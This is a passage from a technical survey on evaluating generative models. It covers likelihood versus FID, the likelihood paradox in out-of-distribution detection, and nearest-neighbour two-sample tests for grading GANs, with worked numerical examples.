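Using VDM for the last 30% of the schedule improves the likelihood by 0.58 bits per dimension, or about 1,235 nats per image, and leaves FID almost unchanged. Raising that share from 30% to 80% leaves the likelihood unchanged but makes FID nearly four times worse. So even in models that people use, either measure can change a lot while the other barely changes.

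Esfandiari and colleagues explain this by noting that the noisiest steps determine the image's overall structure, which matters most for how it looks, while the last steps determine the exact pixel values, to which likelihood is very sensitive. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* likewise describes likelihood as sensitive to fine details and individual pixel values. Its model reached 2.50 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10.

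Flows trained on noisy images show a similar split. *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising* reports that too little training noise gives rich textures but poor overall structure, while too much gives accurate structure but blurred details.

The merged model also shows that a model can have both good likelihood and good samples. With VDM handling 30% of the schedule, it matched or beat both VDM and EDM on likelihood and FID. On 32-by-32 ImageNet, an even split matched VDM's likelihood of 3.72 bits per dimension and had an FID of 6.58, against 7.38 for EDM and 9.85 for VDM. *Likelihood Matching for Diffusion Models* (2025) also reports that a new training objective improved both likelihood and FID, although its likelihood objective differs from those usually used for diffusion models.

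The flow in *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models* set a record of 2.99 bits per dimension on 64-by-64 ImageNet pictures with uniform dequantization noise, but training with that kind of noise gave no sensible samples. This resembles the noise mixture but has a different cause. Sampling ran into constant numerical problems, probably because the narrow noise made the flow hard to invert accurately. Separate versions, trained with Gaussian noise and given the class of each image, reached an FID as low as 2.66.

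Among those noisier versions, likelihood and sample quality improved together. FID improved as the training loss fell, both during a single run and across networks of different depths. Theis and colleagues had similarly mentioned a 2013 finding that models with better likelihoods were also better at fooling human observers. They warned that the correlation might disappear for models trained on different objectives, and later results support that warning. Log-likelihood seems to be a reasonable guide to sample quality when comparing versions of one model trained in the same way, but a poor one when the training objectives differ.

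### Better scores with worse estimates and predictions

The same kind of disagreement occurs in ordinary statistics, with models small enough to check. Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) looked first at Bayesian posteriors in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* A posterior is a probability distribution over a model's parameters, given the data. It is often too hard to compute exactly, so researchers approximate it, and they commonly choose between approximations by their log-likelihood on test data.

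In one example, the data followed a sloping line with noise that grew from left to right, and the model wrongly assumed constant noise. The exact posterior put the slope between 0.63 and 1.07 with 95% probability. Approximations that exaggerated the uncertainty had higher test log-likelihoods, because their wider predictions covered more of the scattered points. The one with the highest test log-likelihood put the slope between −0.29 and 1.99, a range that includes zero, so a researcher who chose it would no longer conclude that the two variables were related.

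This can also happen when the model is correct. Deshpande and colleagues fitted a correct model to ten data points, and some inaccurate approximations had higher test log-likelihood than the exact posterior. Test log-likelihood measures how close the predictions are to the true distribution of the data, not how close the approximation is to the exact posterior. With so little data, the exact posterior's predictions can be some way from the true distribution, and an inaccurate approximation can happen to predict better.

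Log-likelihood can also disagree with other measures of prediction. Deshpande and colleagues generated 100,000 training points along the line $y = x$, with noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. One model had the right line but assumed Gaussian noise. The other assumed Laplace noise but had its intercept fixed at 0.45 instead of 0. On 395,000 test points, the second model had the higher log-likelihood, −1.389 against −1.420, with a standard error of about 0.002, but its point predictions were worse, with a root mean squared error of 1.025 against 1.000.

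Both numbers are correct, since the second model describes the spread of outcomes better and the first gives better single guesses. Deshpande and colleagues still consider test log-likelihood a compelling choice for many prediction problems. Among scores that depend only on the density at the observed value, it is essentially the only one that the true distribution alone maximises on average. When a particular quantity matters more than the whole distribution, they recommend a score designed for it, such as squared error for a mean.

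## High likelihood for simple and unrealistic inputs

A model with a likelihood gives a density for each input as well as an average over a test set. Researchers long hoped to use this density to recognise unfamiliar inputs, so that a classifier could refuse to label any input with a low density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested the idea in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) by training Glow on one collection of images and scoring another. The table gives the results in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. FashionMNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothes.

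| Trained on | Tested on | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| SVHN | SVHN | 2.057 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |
| MNIST | MNIST | 1.262 |

A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles assigned a higher likelihood to SVHN's images of house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 photographs. The difference was 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 2,290 nats per image. Similarly, a model trained on images of clothes assigned a higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to new images of clothes.

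The whole distribution of SVHN scores lay higher, so outliers don't explain this likelihood reversal. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal in a VAE and in PixelCNN, an autoregressive model that predicts an image pixel by pixel. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glows made almost no difference, and the gap was present throughout training. Images of a single colour scored best, at 0.589. The reversal goes only one way, since a Glow trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood than house numbers.

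### Simple images rank highest

Models can also favor simpler images within a single dataset. In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) sorted the CIFAR-10 test images by density under several models. Images with smooth backgrounds and large even areas had the highest density, and cluttered, textured ones had the lowest. They then measured the rank correlation between high density and small JPEG file size, which is 1 when the two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.90 for PixelCNN++ (an improved PixelCNN), 0.76 for a diffusion model and 0.73 for iGPT, which predicts pixels much as a language model predicts words. The diffusion model had learned from ImageNet instead of CIFAR-10, yet its order had a correlation of 0.89 with PixelCNN++'s.

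Lu and colleagues then trained new iGPT, PixelCNN++ and Glow models on a single image, the CIFAR-10 training image to which all three original models gave the lowest density. iGPT still ranked the test images almost as before, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.96 with its original order, and Glow's correlations were 0.84 to 0.89. PixelCNN++'s correlation fell to 0.13, and it seemed to rank images by how closely their colours and textures matched the training image. All three models largely kept their original order when trained on the tenth of the images with the lowest density.

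So for iGPT and Glow, the order can't simply reflect how common each kind of image was in training. It isn't entirely built into the networks either, because the orders from untrained iGPT and PixelCNN++ models had almost no correlation with the orders after training. For Glow, though, the correlation was already 0.48.

The one exception to this pattern was DINOv2, one of two networks Lu and colleagues tested that extract features rather than generate images. Its density-like scores ranked CIFAR-10 images in an order unrelated to those of the diffusion model, PixelCNN++ and iGPT. Lu and colleagues suspect the cause was enlarging such small images to the size DINOv2 takes, because on larger ImageNet images its ranking agreed with those of the other networks tested.

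### Blurred photographs and cartoons

In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) searched for the images to which diffusion models give the highest density. Their sampler works like an ordinary one until it reaches a chosen noise level, then moves approximately towards the image with the highest density among those the noisy image could become. On CIFAR-10, they compared its images with 512 ordinary samples at different noise levels, and no ordinary sample had a higher likelihood.

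The high-density images were poor. Switching at a high noise level gave nearly blank images, a moderate level gave cartoon-like drawings even though the training data contained no cartoons, and a low level gave blurry pictures. Blurring real photographs of faces also raised their likelihood every time, and stronger blur raised it more.

Karczewski and colleagues report a 97% correlation between likelihood and the amount of information in an image, measured by PNG file size. That figure probably overstates the relationship for ordinary photographs, because it comes from 1,344 images, 192 at each of seven blur settings, and only one setting was no blur.

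Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues (2022), in *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models*, found that a diffusion model's likelihood estimates did not match human judgement or other measures of how crowded an image's neighbourhood is. Rao and Moyer (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow*, also observed the bias towards simple images in the newer rectified flows, the straight-path version of flow matching behind image generators such as FLUX.

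### Variance and entropy

Nalisnick and colleagues attributed the reversal to variance. SVHN pixels have roughly the same mean as CIFAR-10 pixels but vary less, so SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. For a version of Glow that stretches space equally everywhere, they derived an approximate formula in which the dataset with the smaller variance gets the higher likelihood. Shrinking the variance by moving pixel values towards mid-grey did raise the likelihood of both datasets.

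Lu and colleagues tested the variance explanation by adding faint noise to SVHN. The noise raised the pixel variance only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still far below CIFAR-10's 0.06262, but SVHN's likelihood dropped below CIFAR-10's. Variance therefore can't be the general explanation. The test doesn't directly contradict the formula, though, because the amount of stretching in their Glow model differed between images and determined almost the whole ranking.

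Entropy explains the noise result better. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* applies the identity for average log-likelihood to data from outside the training distribution. If such data have distribution $r$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim r}[\log q(x)] = -\mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, q) - H(r)$$

Low entropy raises the score, and a poor match with the model lowers it. Even if the model is perfect, so that $q = p$, the foreign data score higher whenever

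$$H(p) - H(r) > \mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p)$$

For example, let $p$ be a standard Gaussian in every dimension, and let $r$ be a Gaussian with the same centre but half the standard deviation. Per dimension, the entropy of $r$ is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats lower than that of $p$, and the KL divergence of $r$ from $p$ is 0.318 nats. The average log-likelihood under $p$ is therefore 0.375 nats per dimension higher for points from $r$ than for points from $p$, or 1,152 nats higher in 3,072 dimensions. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* also gives a bound for individual pairs of points, which implies that the point from $r$ has the higher likelihood in more than 99.8% of pairs.

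Faint noise can add a lot of entropy to images while barely changing their pixel variance, as in the noisy house numbers (SVHN). Lu and colleagues give the noise variance as 0.0064, but the tiny change in pixel variance suggests that 0.0064 was the standard deviation, or about 1.6 grey levels. Noise of that width has an entropy of about 2.75 bits per value. No model can average below 2.75 bits per dimension on images with this noise, whereas clean SVHN scored 2.389 in the 2018 experiment.

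The entropy account is hard to test directly on photographs because nobody can measure their entropy accurately. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, manipulated the entropy instead. The method disturbs an input more strongly the less it resembles a stored set of training examples, which adds more entropy to unfamiliar images. This restored the expected order of likelihoods, even when the flow received only noise in place of the image. The result supports the link between entropy and likelihood, but the comparison with stored examples identified the unfamiliar images, since the flow did not need the images as input.

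### The densest point and the typical region

It may seem contradictory that a model gives its highest density to images it never generates. In many dimensions this is normal, and a Gaussian shows why. The density of a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions is highest at the centre and falls with distance $r$ as $e^{-r^2/2}$. But the volume available at distance $r$ grows as $r^{d-1}$, so the probability of landing at that distance is proportional to

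$$r^{d-1} e^{-r^2/2}$$

For a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, the density of a sample's distance $r$ from the centre peaks at $r = \sqrt{d-1}$. In 3,072 dimensions the peak is at about 55.4, and more than 99.9% of samples lie between 53 and 58 from the centre. The log-density at the centre is about 1,536 nats higher than at a typical sample, yet fewer than one sample in a trillion falls within a distance of 50 from the centre. Information theorists call the region where nearly all samples fall the typical set.

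Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, give the example of a Gaussian centred on an all-grey image. The all-grey image has the highest density, but samples from the Gaussian never look grey. They argue that images from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, are similar under a model of CIFAR-10, which gives them a high likelihood but never generates them.

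They therefore proposed flagging inputs whose likelihood is unusually high or low. The test compares the average log-likelihood of a batch with that of the training data. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged 42% of two-image SVHN batches and all ten-image SVHN batches, and wrongly flagged about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches.

The typicality test fails when two different kinds of image have similar likelihoods. A Glow model trained on celebrity faces gave CIFAR-10 images almost the same distribution of likelihoods as new faces, so no threshold could separate them. A PixelCNN trained on pictures of clothes gave similar likelihoods to pictures of letters, and the test flagged only 1% of the batches of letters, even with 25 images in each. Single inputs are even harder to test, and *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) concluded that nobody had yet made typicality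 work on them for general distributions.

Typicality explains how an image can have a high density yet almost never appear among the samples, but not why simple images in particular have high densities.

### Pixel detail and estimation error

Nalisnick and colleagues suspected that the models were capturing low-level pixel statistics instead of the content of the images. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar in photographs, so a model can predict most of an image without representing what it shows. Suppose a model predicts each colour value from its neighbour, with Gaussian errors that have a standard deviation of 8 grey levels. An image whose neighbouring values differ by 2 levels then scores 1.09 nats per value higher than one whose neighbouring values differ by 12. Over 3,072 values, the difference is about 3,360 nats, regardless of what the images show.

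This would explain why models trained on different datasets rank images similarly, and how a model could learn this ranking from a single training image. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* cites two findings on flows that are consistent with this. Kirichenko and colleagues found that flows learn generic image features, and Schirrmeister and colleagues found that low-level features dominate the likelihood.

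The pixel account is compatible with the entropy account, because smooth images tend to come from low-entropy datasets. Researchers disagree about whether a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would also show the reversal. Zhang and colleagues argued in 2021 that it wouldn't, and that the reversal comes from errors in estimating the distribution. If house-number pictures never occur in the distribution behind CIFAR-10, a perfect model gives them zero density and a log-likelihood of minus infinity. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* accepts that poor fit may be part of the cause, because real models give these pictures high likelihoods.

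Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, reply that even the slightest Gaussian noise on the data makes the density positive everywhere. But a positive density can still be extremely small. With noise one grey level wide, a picture well away from every possible CIFAR-10 photograph would score hundreds of bits per dimension, as in the lookup-table example. The reversal would occur under a perfect model only if the distribution behind CIFAR-10 included photographs much closer to SVHN's images, and nobody knows how often it would produce them. Estimation error is therefore a plausible part of the explanation for this pair of datasets, although the Gaussian example proves that a reversal can occur without it.

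### Single-point densities change with coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh have a more basic objection to using density to find unusual inputs. A change of units shifts every log-density by the same amount, but a non-linear change of variables can shift the log-densities of different points by different amounts and so reverse their ranking.

Suppose a distribution of incomes has a density of 0.00003 per euro at 20,000 euros and 0.00002 per euro at 40,000, so the lower income has the higher density. Recording the natural logarithm of income instead multiplies each density by the income, which gives 0.6 and 0.8. The higher income now has the higher density, although the people and their incomes are the same. If we record each person's percentile on a scale from 0 to 1, the density is 1 everywhere, and neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can single anyone out.

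The order can in fact be anything. For a positive density $p$ on a line and any continuous score $s$ that stays above some positive number, define the new coordinate

$$z(x) = \int_0^x \frac{p(t)}{s(t)}\,dt$$

The map stretches space by $p(x)/s(x)$ at $x$, so dividing $p(x)$ by that factor gives the density in the new coordinate, $s(x)$. Le Lan and Dinh prove the same result for many dimensions using a map that changes only one coordinate. They also prove that in two or more dimensions, an invertible map can swap the densities of a normal point and an outlier while leaving the distribution unchanged.

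Pixels are only one possible set of coordinates for an image, and their values depend on the camera, colour scale and image processing. So even with a perfect density, we can't identify unusual images without a further assumption about what "unusual" means.

The argument rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't explain the pattern researchers observed, because arbitrary coordinates could favour complex images as easily as simple ones. The PixelCNN in the 2018 experiments also showed the reversal, even though it gave whole-number pixel values probabilities rather than densities, and probabilities don't change under an invertible relabelling. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that their construction doesn't carry over directly to discrete data, where the arbitrary choice is how finely to divide the values into categories.

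### Tables are mostly an exception

In tabular data, low density is often a good sign of an unusual record. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested NICE, a simple normalizing flow, on 47 tables from ADBench, an anomaly-detection benchmark. They trained the flow on half of the normal records, then used it to score the other half and all the anomalies.

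Their main measure was AUROC, the probability that a random normal record gets a higher likelihood than a random anomaly. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the anomaly gets the higher likelihood more often than not. For comparison, they cite an AUROC of 0.064 for Glow on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The flow averaged 0.858 across the 47 tables, the best result of 14 methods, and the runner-up averaged 0.836. The flow fell below 0.5 only on the yeast table, where it scored 0.465. Eight of the 13 other methods also fell below 0.5 on that table.

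Kim and colleagues don't count yeast as a reversal. They count a reversal only when most other methods beat the flow and even the narrowest of those wins exceeds a set margin. The rule is lenient, since one method that is barely ahead of the flow can keep the result from counting as a failure. But the conclusion doesn't depend on this rule, because no method beat the flow by more than 0.166 on any table.

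The averages are probably optimistic. For every method, Kim and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest mean AUROC across these same tables. Someone looking for unknown anomalies couldn't do that, because it requires knowing which records are anomalies. All the methods had this advantage, so it affects their scores more than the differences between them, although a lead of 0.02 could partly reflect which settings Kim and colleagues tried.

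They give two reasons for the difference between tables and images. The first is the number of dimensions. In the Gaussian example, the narrow distribution gains 0.375 nats per dimension, which adds up to 1,152 nats for an image but less than 4 for a table with ten columns. To test this, they reduced images to fewer components before training a flow. With CIFAR-100 (a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes) as the normal data and SVHN as the anomalies, AUROC rose from 0.084 with 1,024 components to 0.349 with 30. This is still worse than guessing, so the number of dimensions alone doesn't explain the reversal.

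The other reason is that columns in a table usually depend on each other less than neighbouring pixels do. Kim and colleagues estimated the effective number of dimensions in each dataset, which was at most 2% of the number of pixel values for four image datasets and between 39% and 81% of the number of columns for four example tables. Tables with thousands of strongly related columns, such as genetic data, may therefore behave more like images.

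### Judging inputs and judging models

The reversal is evidence against using density to judge single inputs, but not necessarily against using average log-likelihood to judge models. The entropy of the data cancels when different models are compared on the same dataset, but not when different datasets are compared under one model.

The 2018 results include both comparisons. Under the model trained on CIFAR-10, house numbers score better than photographs. But on house numbers, the model trained on SVHN scores 2.057 bits per dimension and the one trained on CIFAR-10 scores 2.389, where lower is better. The gap is about 707 nats per image. On handwritten digits, the model trained on MNIST beats the one trained on clothes by about 310 nats. In both cases, the model trained on the same kind of image as the test set has the better average score. An invertible change of coordinates doesn't affect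 this kind of comparison either, because it leaves the gap between two models' scores the same.

The ranking experiments are also weak evidence about average likelihoods. Lu and colleagues found that a Glow trained on one image ranks the test images in much the same order as a Glow trained on all of CIFAR-10, but a rank correlation does not depend on how high the likelihoods are. Two models can rank images in the same order and still differ by thousands of nats on every image. The noise mixture, for instance, ranks photographs in almost exactly the same order as its good component does.

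Grading a density model by how well it detects unfamiliar inputs would be equally wrong. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that estimating $p(x)$ is a different task from deciding whether $x$ came from some other distribution. Among flows of various sizes trained on celebrity faces, it found no strong association between a model's quality and its ability to detect CIFAR-10 images. On tabular data, Kim and colleagues found that NICE detected anomalies better than RealNVP, a more flexible flow.

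The image results give an indirect reason for caution about average log-likelihood. If smoothness and fine texture account for most of the difference in likelihood between images, they may also account for much of the difference between models. A model could then gain 100 nats by predicting neighbouring pixels better, without drawing better objects. This explanation fits the merged diffusion model, whose likelihood improved a lot while its FID barely changed.

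## The nearest-neighbour two-sample test

Mark Schilling (1986) and Norbert Henze (1988) developed the nearest-neighbour test long before deep generative models existed. *Sequential change-point detection based on nearest neighbors* (2016) explains that the test relies on two sets of points from the same distribution mixing well, so that a point's nearest neighbour is often in the other set.

### The same-sample proportion

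To compute the statistic, put $n$ real and $m$ generated points into one pool of $N = n + m$ points, and find the $k$ nearest neighbours of each. Let $I_i(r)$ be 1 if the $r$-th nearest neighbour of point $i$ comes from the same set as point $i$, and 0 if it doesn't. The same-sample proportion is the average over all points and all their neighbours:

$$T = \frac{1}{Nk}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{r=1}^{k} I_i(r)$$

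If the two distributions agree, the labels "real" and "generated" have nothing to do with where the points are. A real point has $N-1$ possible neighbours, of which $n-1$ are real, so each of its neighbours is real with probability $(n-1)/(N-1)$. The same argument works for generated points, and averaging over both sets gives

$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{n(n-1) + m(m-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

For equal sets of $n$ points this simplifies to $(n-1)/(2n-1)$, which is slightly below one half because a point can't be its own neighbour. It doesn't depend on $k$, and with 2,000 points in each set it is 0.49987.

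With sets of unequal size, the expected value can be far from one half. For 100 real and 900 generated points it is 0.82, because most points are generated and so are most of their neighbours. A score of 0.82 would be a good result here but a poor one with sets of equal size.

### A permutation test with eight points

Suppose the real points are at 1.0, 2.0, 3.1 and 4.3 on a line, the generated points are at 10.0, 11.0, 12.1 and 13.3, and $k = 1$. Every point's nearest neighbour is from its own sample, so the same-sample proportion is 1, while the expected value is 3/7, or about 0.43.

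We can see how often chance alone would do this by keeping the eight points where they are and changing their labels. There are 70 ways to label four of the eight points "real". Only two give a proportion of 1: the original labels and the same labels swapped. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the labels were assigned at random, is therefore 2/70, or about 0.029. At the usual 5% level, the test rejects the hypothesis that the two distributions are the same.

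Six relabellings give the next-highest proportion, 0.75. A result of 0.75 would have a p-value of 8/70, or 0.11, so with four points in each set only perfect separation is significant.

Two sets of 20 points already have about 138 billion possible relabellings, too many to list, so in practice the test uses a random selection. If $b$ of $B$ random relabellings give a proportion at least as high as the original, the p-value is $(b+1)/(B+1)$. With 199 relabellings, the lowest possible p-value is 0.005.

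Relabelling doesn't move any points, so their neighbours stay the same. *Permutation tests in the two-sample problem for functional data* (2016) describes storing the neighbours in a table with a row for each point and $k$ columns, then recounting only the matches after each relabelling.

The permutation test keeps the rate of false alarms at or below the chosen level for any distribution and any number of points, provided the points are independent. If a medical table contains several records from each patient, those records will often be each other's nearest neighbours. The proportion for the real data will be high even if the model has learned the distribution of single records perfectly.

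### The limit for large samples

As the sets grow, neighbours get closer, until the densities hardly change over the distance between them. Let $f$ be the density of the real data and $g$ the density of the generated data, and suppose the sets are equal in size. Close to a location $x$, the share of points that are real is then about $f(x)/(f(x)+g(x))$. This is also the probability that a real point at $x$ has a real neighbour. Averaging it over the real points, and the corresponding share over the generated points, gives two limits that Chen (2026), in *Dimension Changes the Scale-Signal Channel in Nearest-Neighbor Two-Sample Testing*, credits to Schilling:

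$$\int \frac{f(x)^2}{f(x)+g(x)}\,dx \qquad\text{and}\qquad \int \frac{g(x)^2}{f(x)+g(x)}\,dx$$

The same-sample proportion approaches the mean of the two, which simplifies to

$$T \to 1 - \int \frac{f(x)\,g(x)}{f(x)+g(x)}\,dx$$

The limit is 1/2 if and only if the two densities are equal everywhere except on a set of zero volume, and it is 1 if they don't overlap. *Power properties of the two-sample test based on the nearest neighbors graph* (Kanekar, 2025) shows that the limit doesn't depend on the number of neighbours $k$, as long as $k$ grows more slowly than the number of points.

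The formula allows a direct comparison with log-likelihood. Suppose a model is perfect except that a share $s$ of its samples is static, which never resembles real data. Then $g = (1-s)f$ wherever there are real data, and the limit is $1/(2-s)$. The limit is the same if the model instead produces no static but never generates a share $s$ of the real data.

Log-likelihood, by contrast, falls to minus infinity for the omission but by only $-\ln(1-s)$ nats for the static.

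| Share of samples that are static | Limit of the same-sample proportion | Loss of log-likelihood in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.50025 | 0.001 |
| 10% | 0.526 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.667 | 0.69 |
| 99% | 0.990 | 4.61 |

The noise mixture in the last row gets almost the worst possible score here, although its static barely changed its score in bits per dimension. But the first row shows that the same-sample proportion is no better than log-likelihood at revealing rare faults. If one generated person in 1,000 has an income of a billion euros, the proportion rises by only 0.00025. It rises by the same amount if the model leaves out a group that makes up one person in 1,000, an omission that log-likelihood would penalise without limit.

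Small differences spread over the whole distribution are also hard to detect. For two Gaussians whose means differ by $t$ standard deviations, with $t$ small, Chen's expansion gives a limiting proportion of about $1/2 + t^2/8$. A shift of a tenth of a standard deviation raises the proportion by only about 0.00125.

### Grading GANs by 1-NN accuracy

A 1-nearest-neighbour (1-NN) classifier gives a point the same label as its nearest neighbour. Its leave-one-out accuracy is the fraction of points it labels correctly when it labels each one using all the other points in the pool. A prediction is correct exactly when the point and its nearest neighbour come from the same set, so this accuracy is the same-sample proportion for $k = 1$.

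For larger $k$, the classifier's accuracy and the same-sample proportion differ. If three of a point's five nearest neighbours come from its own set, a majority vote classifies the point correctly, so it counts as 1 towards the accuracy but 0.6 towards the proportion.

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *An empirical study on evaluation metrics of generative adversarial networks*, used 1-NN accuracy to grade GANs. They attribute the idea to Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), who used a different version in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*. Lopez-Paz and Oquab split the pooled points at random into a training part and a test part, then predicted each test point's label from its $k$ nearest training points, with $k$ equal to the square root of the number of training points. Splitting the data leaves fewer points for the test, but it makes each prediction a coin toss when the distributions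 agree, so the binomial distribution gives a p-value without any relabelling.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab applied this to DCGANs, an early kind of GAN built from convolutional networks. They trained the models on photographs of bedrooms and of faces, for between 1 and 200 epochs and with different network widths, and tested each one on 10,000 held-out examples. On raw pixels, all their tests distinguished real from generated images almost perfectly, however good the images looked, because the generators left faint checkerboard patterns in their images.

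Lopez-Paz and Oquab then replaced the pixels with features from ResNet-34, a network pretrained to classify photographs. With these features, the tests gave different scores to different GANs. They thought the rankings could help researchers choose a model or decide when to stop training, though they acknowledged that the rankings were hard to evaluate objectively.

Xu and colleagues also used ResNet-34 features and first checked 1-NN accuracy on sets of images with known faults. Accuracy rose when they mixed more GAN images into a set of real ones. It also rose when they grouped the real images into 50 clusters and either removed clusters or replaced each image in a cluster with the cluster's centre. It hardly changed when they shifted real images by up to four pixels or rotated them by up to 15 degrees, which is desirable because the content was the same.

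They then compared four GANs, using 2,000 held-out real images and 2,000 generated ones for each. They describe the images as celebrity faces in the text but as bedrooms in the caption of the results table. The first row below compares real images with other real images. WGAN, WGAN-GP and LSGAN are GANs with different training objectives. MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) is another two-sample statistic, and lower values are better.

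| Generated set | Accuracy, all points | Accuracy, real points | Accuracy, generated points | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real images | 0.499 | 0.495 | 0.503 | 0.019 |
| WGAN-GP | 0.812 | 0.765 | 0.860 | 0.194 |
| DCGAN | 0.825 | 0.759 | 0.892 | 0.205 |
| LSGAN | 0.871 | 0.804 | 0.938 | 0.232 |
| WGAN | 0.920 | 0.880 | 0.961 | 0.270 |

All four were far from the real distribution, and the two statistics ranked them in the same order. For a rough comparison, the large-sample formula gives 0.812 for a model that is perfect except that 77% of its samples are static. The comparison is rough because 2,000 images are very sparse in a space of 512 features, so neighbours aren't close enough for the formula to hold.

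The order of the top two, WGAN-GP and DCGAN, is uncertain because the gap between them is only about one and a half standard errors. The gap is 0.013, and its standard error would be about 0.009 if the 4,000 predictions were independent. They aren't quite independent, because points share neighbours, so the standard error is approximate.

### Separate accuracies for real and generated points

Xu and colleagues recommend reporting the accuracy for real and generated points separately, because one can be low while the other is high. Suppose the real points are at 0, 2, 10 and 12, and a model generates 0.9, 1.1, 10.9 and 11.1. Every point's nearest neighbour is a generated point, so the accuracy is 0 for real points and 1 for generated points. The overall accuracy is 0.5, close to the 0.43 expected for a perfect model, even though the generated points are bunched in two tight pairs.

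Xu and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour accuracy was higher for generated images than for real ones with all four GANs. They argue that GAN images collapse towards a few typical cases, so real images near those cases have generated nearest neighbours, while the nearest neighbours of generated images are mostly other generated images.

They also compare DCGAN and WGAN-GP in this way, and suggest that DCGAN covers the real images better but that its own images are more collapsed. The evidence for better coverage is weak, since the accuracies for real points differ by only 0.006, less than the standard error of either. The difference for generated points is 0.032, about three standard errors, and is less likely to be due to chance.

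For sets of equal size, the two accuracies must agree when there are enough points. Chen notes that the difference between Schilling's two integrals is $\int (f-g)$, which is zero because both densities integrate to 1. A clear gap between the accuracies of equal-sized sets therefore means that the points are too sparse for the limit to apply. Image data are normally this sparse, and the gap then contains information that the overall accuracy lacks.

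Chen demonstrated this with two sets of 100 Gaussian points in 100 dimensions, one drawn from a distribution with an 8% larger standard deviation. On average, this moved the same-sample proportion by only 0.23 standard deviations, far too little to detect. But points in the less spread-out set had more neighbours from their own set and points in the other had fewer, and the difference between the two counts moved by 3.86 standard deviations. A test that combined both counts detected the change 97% of the time at the 5% level.

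A shift in the mean, by contrast, raised both accuracies by nearly the same amount, so it moved the same-sample proportion by 2.65 standard deviations but left the difference between them almost unchanged. In two dimensions, the 8% change in spread produced no measurable difference between the accuracies.

The GAN results therefore don't prove that the images had collapsed onto a few cases, because generated images that are all slightly too close to the average would also have a higher accuracy than real ones. The samples vary too little in either case, and distinguishing the two faults would require looking at the images or their clusters.

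The same effect can make a test that uses only one of the two counts miss a difference between the distributions. Kanekar's statistic is the number of links from points in the first set to neighbours in the second. The traditional one-sided test rejects only when this number is unusually low. If the second set is more tightly packed, points in the first set have more neighbours in it than expected, so the number rises and the test does not reject.

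In Kanekar's simulations with 25 dimensions, the one-sided test had almost no power to detect some differences of this kind, even fairly large ones with 20,000 points. A two-sided test, which also rejects when the number is unusually high, detected them about as well as differences in the other direction. If the real images are the first set, the one-sided test would pass the sort of GAN that Xu and colleagues describe, so Kanekar's recommendation to use the two-sided test matters for grading models.

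### How many neighbours to use

In the eight-point example, the same-sample proportion stays at 1 for $k = 2$ and $k = 3$. With $k = 4$ it drops to 0.75, because each point has only three others in its own set. With $k = 7$, every other point is a neighbour, so the proportion is 3/7 whatever the labels are. A very large $k$ therefore makes the test useless, while a very small $k$ makes it noisy because each point contributes only one or two comparisons.

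Kanekar tested values of $k$ from 2 to 100 on sets of 12,000 and 8,000 Gaussian points, and the power of the two-sided test generally rose with $k$. Power also rose with $k$ in an experiment on news articles, which used values from 1 to 40. One set contained 500 baseball articles, and the other contained 500 articles, a varying share of them about hockey. A language model had turned each article into a list of numbers, which Kanekar reduced to 200 numbers.

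Based on these experiments, Kanekar suggests using up to $N/30$ neighbours, which would be 33 for the news articles and 133 for the 4,000 images in the GAN comparison. One reason for the limit is that the normal approximation becomes less accurate as $k$ grows. The approximation gives a p-value faster than a permutation test, which uses relabelling instead.

Trying several values of $k$ and reporting the lowest p-value is wrong, because each extra value adds another chance of a false alarm. One can either choose $k$ in advance or repeat the whole search over $k$ for every relabelling. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (Stolte, Kappenberg and colleagues, 2023), a review of 118 methods, describes later nearest-neighbour tests that avoid the choice of $k$ or deal better with sets of unequal size.

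When grading a model, a larger $k$ can miss faults that only show up at short distances, because it averages over a wider region around each point. 1-NN accuracy is more local but noisier.

### Computing time

Finding the neighbours by comparing every pair of points takes time proportional to $N^2$, and 20,000 points require about 200 million distances. Relabelling is quicker, because 300 relabellings with $k = 10$ require only 60 million look-ups in the table of neighbours.

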